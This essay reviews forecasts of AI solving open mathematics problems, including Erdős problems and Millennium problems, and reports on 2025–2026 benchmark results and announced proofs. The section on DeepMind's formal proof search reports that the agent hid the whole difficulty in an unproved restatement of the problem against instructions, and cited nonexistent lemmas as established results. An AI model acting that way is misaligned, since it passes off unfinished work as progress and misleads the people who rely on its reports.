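Tenev's announcement gave neither a date nor a definition for "mathematical superintelligence", so nobody can check his statement that it was "getting closer by the minute". He had been more specific in a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About ...*, where he said AI was a couple of years away from solving math problems better than any human. He also guessed that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each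 in 2000, in 2029, or in 2028 with human help. He said the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, "might be 2026", and he gave 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

By early April 2026, Tenev and Harmonic's other founder, Tudor Achim, had predicted on the podcast Summation that the first Millennium problem would be solved by 2027 or 2028. In about November 2025, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, had expected it to take much longer.

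| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenev | 2024 | Navier–Stokes solution | "might be 2026" | September 2026 |
| Tenev | 2024 | Riemann hypothesis proof | 2029 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | about November 2025 | Next Millennium problem | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus users | about November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis proof | December 2059 | November 2026 |
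| Tenev and Achim | by April 2026 | First Millennium problem | by 2027–2028 | September 2026 |

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

Tenev did well on these dates. Where he was wrong about a Millennium problem, he was too cautious. He was too hopeful about the Mathematical Olympiad, guessing "maybe 2024" for a win, when Aristotle reached gold-medal level in 2025. The Metaculus users were off by 33 years on the Riemann hypothesis. Their forecast for the next Millennium problem was closer than it looks, because they gave about a one-in-four chance to dates before October 2028.

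Short-range forecasts were easier to get right. In a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters put the chance that an AI would solve one before July 2025 at 1%, and none did. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is still unsettled. It requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a computer-checked proof alone is not enough. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

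Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a more careful sceptical statement in July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that competitors spend about an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon. The proof came 16 months later. Litt's claim was about what the Olympiad results showed and may still have been right, but anyone who took it to mean that the proof was decades away was wrong.

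### Bloom's claim about December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Bloom wrote in Nguyễn's thread that for almost all the problems on his site, AI "at the moment" could neither solve them nor say anything new about them. Google DeepMind happened to begin testing roughly that claim the same day.

From 2 to 9 December, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and writes its proofs in ordinary language. Its own checking step narrowed the 700 responses to 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these:

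- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.
- 13 were correct and addressed the intended problem.

Of those 13, five pointed to published solutions and three rediscovered solutions that turned out to be published already. The other five appeared to be new, but only two settled a whole problem. The team's experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

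*From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include both new solutions and results of literature searches, and the site's "open" label is unreliable. The five apparently new results, less than 1% of the list, are more useful for judging Bloom's claim. Another system might have found a few more, but that would still be consistent with "almost all".

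In the survey, answers to the wrong question outnumbered useful answers by almost four to one. Most of the misdirected answers arose because Aletheia misread technical terms, but some came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For example, Bloom's site had accurately copied Problem #75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had stated it wrongly. That makes it a little more plausible that the 1997 wording of #124 was also a slip.

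Bloom's suspicion about competition problems also proved reasonable, though for a different problem, #397. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to it, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team.

### From #481 to the unit distance problem

The first successes after #124 did little to change this picture. Aristotle solved #481 within days, but an earlier human proof later turned up. The same happened with #1026, which was at first announced as a new AI-assisted result.

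The claim that AI had solved Problem #728 held up better. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written in Lean from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Like the #124 proof, it covered one version of the problem, and nobody was sure that Erdős had intended that version. GPT-5.2 Pro then supplied a further argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had turned it into a proof that settled the whole problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* calls this the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously with no earlier solution known.

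The result was still modest. Barreto himself stressed that the argument closely followed earlier human work, apparently by Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods.

By June 2026, AI had contributed a method that mathematicians wanted to develop further. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a paper on #1196 whose central idea came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of integers in which no member divides another. The aim is to bound the sum of $1/(a \log a)$ over the members $a$ of such a set. The method uses a random walk on the integers in which each step goes between a number and one of its divisors. The von Mangoldt function $\Lambda$ supplies the odds. It equals $\log p$ at powers of a prime $p$ and 0 elsewhere, and it satisfies

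$$\sum_{d \mid n} \Lambda(d) = \log n,$$

so the weights $\Lambda(d)/\log n$ add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. A walk that keeps moving in one direction along divisibility can meet a primitive set at most once. The chances of meeting its various members therefore total at most 1, which gives a way to bound the sum.

The unit distance problem was much more significant than any of these. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians solved other important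 problems with related techniques, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result.

This success came less than six months after #124, and on a problem that mathematicians had not neglected.

### A test on 353 formal statements

Joseph Myers had proposed a test on the whole of Formal Conjectures, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind reported a similar one limited to Erdős problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. The agent proved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

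The agent starts from the Lean statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof with gaps, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized Lean prover, tries to fill them. If AlphaProof disproves a step or gets stuck, Gemini changes the plan. Other models rank the partial proofs, and the search builds on the better ones. The agent stopped work on an unsolved problem after 3,000 rounds.

The failures often looked like progress. The agent would move the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was a slightly reworded version of the problem, even when the researchers had told it not to. Sometimes it cited a lemma as an established result when no such result existed. Lean catches both failures because each leaves a gap in the proof.

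One of the nine, #125, is closely related to #124. It concerns the integers that can be written as a sum of distinct powers of 3 and distinct powers of 4, with 1 counted as a power of each. Erdős wanted to bound the $m$-th such integer by a constant times $m$. The agent showed that no such bound exists, because for any positive share, there are arbitrarily large $N$ for which these integers make up less than that share of the integers up to $N$.

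The proof uses the gaps left by pairs of nearly equal powers, such as 243 and 256. Closer pairs occur among larger powers, and the proof uses them one after another to thin out the reachable integers. This goes well beyond the counting in Aristotle's proof, but it does not settle the 1996 version of #124.

The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. Some statements were variants or parts of a larger question, so a valid proof could leave the main problem open. Later work also had difficulty with statements. *h1* (2026) reports that a system of the same name proved eight targets from Formal Conjectures, two of them only after their statements were corrected.

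Results on another part of the DeepMind study suggest that the Erdős score also went out of date quickly. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their agent 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it proved 44, or 9%. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that in August, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The comparison slightly favors these newer models, because DeepMind counted only conjectures that people had reviewed and found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. Even so, a threefold rise in about three months is large.

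### FrontierMath Erdős and Bloom's change of view

Bloom had earlier criticized using his website as a benchmark for AI. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, in importance and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them, so a count of solved problems means little. Many of those AI solved were, like #124, obscure and fairly easy.

Bloom did not withdraw the criticism, but by August 2026 it no longer applied to every AI success. He and Adamczewski name three exceptions: the unit distance problem (#90 on the site), #146 and #183, all famous and much studied. They call these solutions "a watershed moment" in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. Bloom then chose the problems for a benchmark himself, so that it would contain only hard and interesting ones. He included a problem only if a human's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

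FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The model works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved conjecture #126, about the prime factors of sums of pairs of integers, at a cost of $247, and disproved #74, about infinite graphs, for $218. Two Claude models (Fable 5 and 5.1) and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none. They did not test any models released later in the autumn.

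Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. This raised the number of conjectures solved to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The model solved #74 and #126 every time, but #548 and #571 only once in three tries each. It made between two and five full attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

The fifth success was #1, which Erdős dated to 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". Like #124, it is about sums of distinct terms. It concerns sets of $n$ positive integers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first $n$ powers of 2 are one example, and the largest of them is $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the ratio of the largest number to $2^n$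 can be as small as one likes. It did so in the original benchmark run, but the solution cost $405, which was over budget, so it does not count toward the score of two.

A 3% score on this list is much stronger evidence of research ability than a similar score on DeepMind's, because Bloom had chosen the problems in advance for their difficulty. The 63 unsolved conjectures also show that AI was still far from being able to solve any problem it was given. Tenev's 2024 forecast that AI would out-reason any human within a couple of years therefore has a mixed record. In 2026 AI systems produced some results that no human mathematician had found, but the same systems failed on most of the hard problems in a controlled test.

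### Whether #124 was a sign of what came next

In the autumn, AI systems solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Alpöge, and both projects relied heavily on Lean, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean long. Williams reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed its steps with several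 proof checkers.

#124 gave little reason to expect any of this. Aristotle's argument needed no long-term plan and no ideas from a distant field, so it did not bear on the obstacles Litt had listed. Tenev's own description of mathematicians points the same way. On the podcast Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* he contrasted those who come up with something new every five to ten years with those who absorb many papers and quickly apply known tricks to new problems. AI was already very good at the second kind of work, he said, and #124 is a clear example of it. His forecasts for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis also came a year before Aristotle's run, so they can't have rested on it.

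The case was better evidence for the method of having an AI system write a proof and Lean check it. The same method made it possible to check 17 million lines in a day. It did not depend on Harmonic's specialized training. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a basic agent in which Gemini simply drafted proofs and read Lean's error messages. It solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the harder ones. General-purpose models also produced the key idea for #1196 and helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

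A careful sceptic in December 2025 could have agreed with everything Bloom said about AI's abilities, and the Gemini survey would have supported that view. The following year would still have surprised them, because no one can infer from a low success rate how fast it will rise. Measuring that requires repeated tests on the same problems, as Myers had proposed.
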